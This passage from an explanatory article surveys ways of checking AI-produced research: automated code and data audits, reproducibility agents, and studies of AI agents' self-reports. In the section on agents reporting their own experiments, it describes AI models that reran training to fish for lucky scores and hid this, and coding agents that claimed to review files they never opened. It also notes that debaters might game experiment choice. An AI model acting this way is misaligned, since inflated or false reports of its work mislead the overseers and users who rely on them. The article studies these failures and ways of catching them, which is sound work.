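The judge pays for the second experiment. Suppose A's lead shrinks to 0.4 points, with a standard error of 0.5. If errors follow the bell curve, this result is

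exp[((0.4 − 1.8)² − (0.4 − 0.3)²) / (2 × 0.5²)] ≈ 49

times as likely under the critic's prediction as under the proposer's. A judge who thought the two explanations equally likely should now be about 98% confident in the critic's. But this compares only two explanations. If B had won by 3 points, both sides would have been badly wrong, and the judge should look for a third.

The usefulness of a difference also depends on the noise. A disagreement of 1 point is useful if the standard error is 0.5 points, but not if it is 5. The last column in this example is a fair comparison only if all the experiments have similar standard errors.

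Debaters could try to manipulate the choice of experiment. One might exaggerate its prediction to steer the judge towards its preferred experiment, so its reward should fall the further its prediction is from the result. Another might copy its opponent's predictions to avoid being proved wrong. If both sides predict the same result for every experiment that could be run with the available resources, none of those experiments can settle their dispute.

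FactReview, by Yue and colleagues, ranks experiments differently, giving priority to runs that test a paper's most important claims. It trains models only for core claims, and only when the budget allows. This is reasonable for a reviewer with no opponent, but it could use its budget to confirm a result that nobody doubts.

### An audit of code, results and data

Scripts and AI reviewers can check some scientific work without running new experiments. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, November 2026) measured how many faults each catches. Its system combines fixed scripts with an AI auditor from a different company than the model that produced the work. The auditor can read the work but can't run the code or see the hidden tests that decide whether the code is correct.

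The table shows how often each part of the system flagged faulty work and sound work. The auditor read each piece of code eight times and each set of results or data four times, and a serious objection in any reading counted as a flag.

| Work checked | Checked by | Faulty work flagged | Sound work flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python functions | Auditor | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| Scientific code, prompt about the whole problem | Auditor | 87.7% | 68.7% |
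| Scientific code, prompt about one step | Auditor | 72.8% | 36.0% |
| Results that contradict their records | Scripts | 49 of 49 | 0 of 74 |
| Results falsified consistently | Scripts | 0 of 25 | 0 of 74 |
| Results falsified consistently | Auditor | 23 of 25 | 12 of 74 |
| Data tables | Scripts | 92 of 140 | 0 of 140 |
| Data tables | Auditor | 65 of 140 | 4 of 140 |
| Data tables | Either | 112 of 140 | 4 of 140 |

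The faulty short functions were hard to catch because they had all passed the visible tests. One reading caught only 10.7% of them. The eighth reading still added about 2 percentage points, so Dong found no fixed limit on the share caught. More readings also produced more false alarms. Twenty readings by three families of models caught 48.2% of the faulty functions and flagged 36.0% of the correct ones.

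Adding a sentence that told the auditor to look for what the visible tests did not cover had a similar effect, raising detection by 30.9 percentage points and false alarms by 20.7. Dong could not show that the extra criticism led to more working programs after one revision.

More capable auditors had mixed results. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from the same company as the program's author, caught 26.4 percentage points fewer of the faulty functions than the standard auditor. It had noticed more problems but rated most of them as minor. When objections of any severity counted, it flagged 59.1% of the faulty functions, compared with 34.5% for the standard auditor, though it also flagged more correct ones. Its settings made its eight readings nearly identical, so the comparison isn't quite fair. In an exploratory comparison with four readings each, GPT-6 Astra caught 11.5 percentage points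 more of the faulty functions than the standard auditor, with about the same rate of false alarms.

Many of the remaining faults may not have been visible to any reader. Two models judged that in 44 of 57 missed cases, the description didn't determine what the hidden tests required. One of those models had helped design the study, and no person checked the ratings. But the finding resembles the problems with BigCodeBench.

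The scientific code came from SciCode, a benchmark that divides research problems into steps with tests written by scientists. The first prompt began with the whole problem, although each program had to perform only one step. Some of the auditor's objections were that the program didn't solve the whole problem. Rewording the prompt nearly halved the false alarms, but detection also fell.

A flag from this auditor is fairly weak evidence. If half of all programs were faulty, a scientific program flagged after eight readings would have a 56% chance of being faulty with the first prompt and 67% with the second. With a single reading, the second prompt flagged 61.7% of faulty programs and 19.8% of correct ones, so a flagged program would have about a 76% chance of being faulty. Eight readings find more faults than one, but they make each flag less reliable.

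The scripts and the auditor caught different falsified results. The scripts compared the numbers in a report with those in the results file and the log, so they found every contradiction, but they could not detect a wrong number that was the same in all three. The auditor often caught those by working out the answer from the code, as when it calculated that a value should be 1 where the report gave 1,000. Rerunning the code also exposed false numbers, but it missed four faults in values near zero because the usual comparison function treats very small differences as rounding.

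On data tables, the scripts were better at finding faults that a simple rule can describe, while the auditor found some faults that required understanding what the columns meant. In one table, it argued that three atoms whose radii differed by 135 picometres could not have an average radius of 1.6 picometres. Somebody had converted that one value to a different unit. The auditor missed all 20 tables with duplicated rows and all 20 in which the values to be predicted were in the wrong order. A program can easily detect duplicated rows, so an auditor that could run code might well have done better.

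Eight of the auditor's 12 flags on supposedly sound results were correct, because Dong had made mistakes while preparing those results.

### Rerunning published work

A well-written paper can describe experiments that nobody carried out properly. *Into the Unknown (2026)* cites an earlier test of AI research agents in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in roughly 80% of tasks. Running the code can expose such results, provided it runs.

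Yue and colleagues tested FactReview on 300 papers, 28 of which came with code. FactReview completed an experiment for 14 of these 28 and obtained usable evidence for only eight, mainly because of missing data or models, incompatible software and crashes. It could repair the software environment up to three times but could not change the experiment. These repairs raised the number of usable runs from 24 to 36 out of 56.

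A completed run counts as evidence about a claim only if it uses the same data, measure and model as the claim. Otherwise an agent might test a small demonstration and report that the full result had failed. Even when the settings match, a discrepancy may be hard to explain. For the paper about city scenes, two runs gave quality scores of 392.46 and 390.18, while the paper reported 368.72 (lower is better). Checking the images and settings didn't explain the difference, so FactReview marked the claim as questionable rather than false.

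Running code made FactReview somewhat more accurate. On the 28 papers with code, it wrongly endorsed 6.5% of flawed or questionable claims when it ran the code and 8.0% when it didn't. FactReview also checks, by reading, whether the experiments were well designed, and this seems to have mattered more. Across all 300 papers, removing that check raised wrong endorsements from 6.8% to 12.7%. These comparisons use different sets of papers, and few runs produced usable evidence, so they don't show that reading is generally more valuable than running code.

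*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes an AI agent that checked 133 figures and tables from 36 papers accepted at one conference. Each paper's authors first listed which results their code should reproduce, how long it would take and what was missing. The agent had 30 minutes for each result. It produced new output for 48 and failed for the other 85.

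In 68 of the 85 failed runs, the agent decided that the authors had nothing to correct. The data might be private, for example, or the full experiment might take too long. Three of the 48 successful runs still revealed something the authors needed to explain or repair. After people reviewed the agent's proposed complaints, authors received 20 of them, covering ten papers. All 20 were eventually resolved, although some results remained unverified.

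The agent relied on the authors' explanations. It requested action for 58.1% of results on those ten papers when it had the completed checklist and 71.8% when the checklist was blank. The extra requests may have been unnecessary, or the agent may have dropped valid criticisms because of the authors' statements. In an earlier experiment that Dong and colleagues mention, rewriting the explanations led an AI system to assess checklist answers more favourably, although the papers had not changed.

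They also describe a separate effort to reproduce papers from a 2026 conference. Its organisers claimed that one paper's result was wrong, but had to withdraw the claim because the reproduction had compared running times in different units. A critic's failed reproduction therefore needs checking as carefully as the original result.

In *Review the Code, Not the Story*, Chen (2026) proposes that authors submit their code and a short list of claims, and that the conference's own AI system run the experiments. Authors would then not control how the experiments are run, but this is only a proposal so far. Better agents should also make replication easier. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Hughes (2026) trained a fairly small model specifically for replication, and it outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on replication tasks it had not seen in training.

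### When AI agents report their own experiments

AI agents now conduct whole research projects, and two studies in 2026 compared the agents' claims with what they had found. In the first, the research organisation Epoch AI asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a new way of training language models. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compared the models' results with SDPO, a method people had recently published that neither model had seen.

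GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading. But it made training much slower, and when Epoch AI compared scores after similar amounts of time, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Their private reasoning showed that they knew this would be misleading. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model that happened to score well). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both write-ups also described the methods in detail without making clear that the methods had little effect or drew on existing work. A critic could have exposed the inflated scores by rerunning the final methods with new random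 seeds, but would have had to know the literature to recognise the borrowed ideas.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found almost the opposite problem. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers, one about the personalities that language models adopt and the other about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. The agent had six days for each and thousands of dollars for computing. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then reviewed the agent's papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

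The agent had not hidden or misrepresented its experiments and had supplied code to reproduce every result. But it had tested its best ideas on small or artificial datasets, abandoned them when they seemed to fail, and then presented the failures as findings. In the second paper, it tried a few signals from inside a model and concluded that no such signal could work. A replay would have confirmed every number without showing that this conclusion was unjustified. As in the example with five runs per method, a weak experiment will usually miss a real effect.

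AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but they listed the fatal ones alongside minor ones, and the agent mostly responded by adding caveats. Since both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether these reviewers would have recognised a good one. It also covered only two questions, and the human reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures.

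The two studies may differ because Epoch AI gave its agents a score to improve, and lucky runs can raise a score. The agent in the study by Kirgis and colleagues instead had to persuade reviewers that it had answered a broad question.

Critics can overstate their work too. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 agents to review collections of code or documents. In two thirds of the runs, the agent didn't open every file it was supposed to review, and in about four fifths of those it didn't tell the user. Runs with such misleading reports missed planted faults almost twice as often as runs that covered every file. A judge should therefore check the log to confirm that a critic opened a file before treating the critic's silence about it as evidence that the file is sound.

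### Where more runs stop helping

Repeating an experiment makes its average more precise, but the average may measure the wrong thing. In the project on model personalities, the agent used a fixed list of words to measure how wordy a model was. One of its AI reviewers asked whether the list might be detecting the topic instead. A small experiment could test this by applying the measure to long and short answers on the same topic. But the judge would still have to decide whether wordiness is a good example of a personality trait, as the agent assumed in its paper.

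A comparison can also be unfair in a way that affects every run equally. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports an analysis by Epoch AI in which one model scored between 74% and 80% on a science test, depending on the settings. On a programming benchmark, changing the software that gives the model its tools moved scores by up to 15 percentage points. If a proposer uses better software for its own model than for its rival's, running each model 64 times makes the result more precise but doesn't remove that advantage.

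Running both models with the same software may be unfair if the software was designed for one of them. The judge may then want to compare each model at its best, and has to decide how much effort each side may spend on improving its own. Similarly, part of the gap between the 35% and 15% figures for GPT-5.6 Sol's method comes from whether competing methods should get the same number of training steps or the same amount of time. Someone who pays for computing by the hour would probably choose equal time.

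The cost of running the experiments is another limit. FactReview's model calls cost about $3 per paper, but the total averaged $14 when it completed an experiment, and it seldom had to train anything large. If one training run takes 20 GPU-hours, the 128 runs needed to detect a half-point difference take 2,560 GPU-hours, most of what Epoch AI gave each agent for its whole project. A proposer can reduce the number of runs needed by claiming less. Showing that A is no more than 2 points worse than B takes far fewer runs than showing that A is half a point better, and the weaker claim may be all the judge needs if A is also much cheaper to use.
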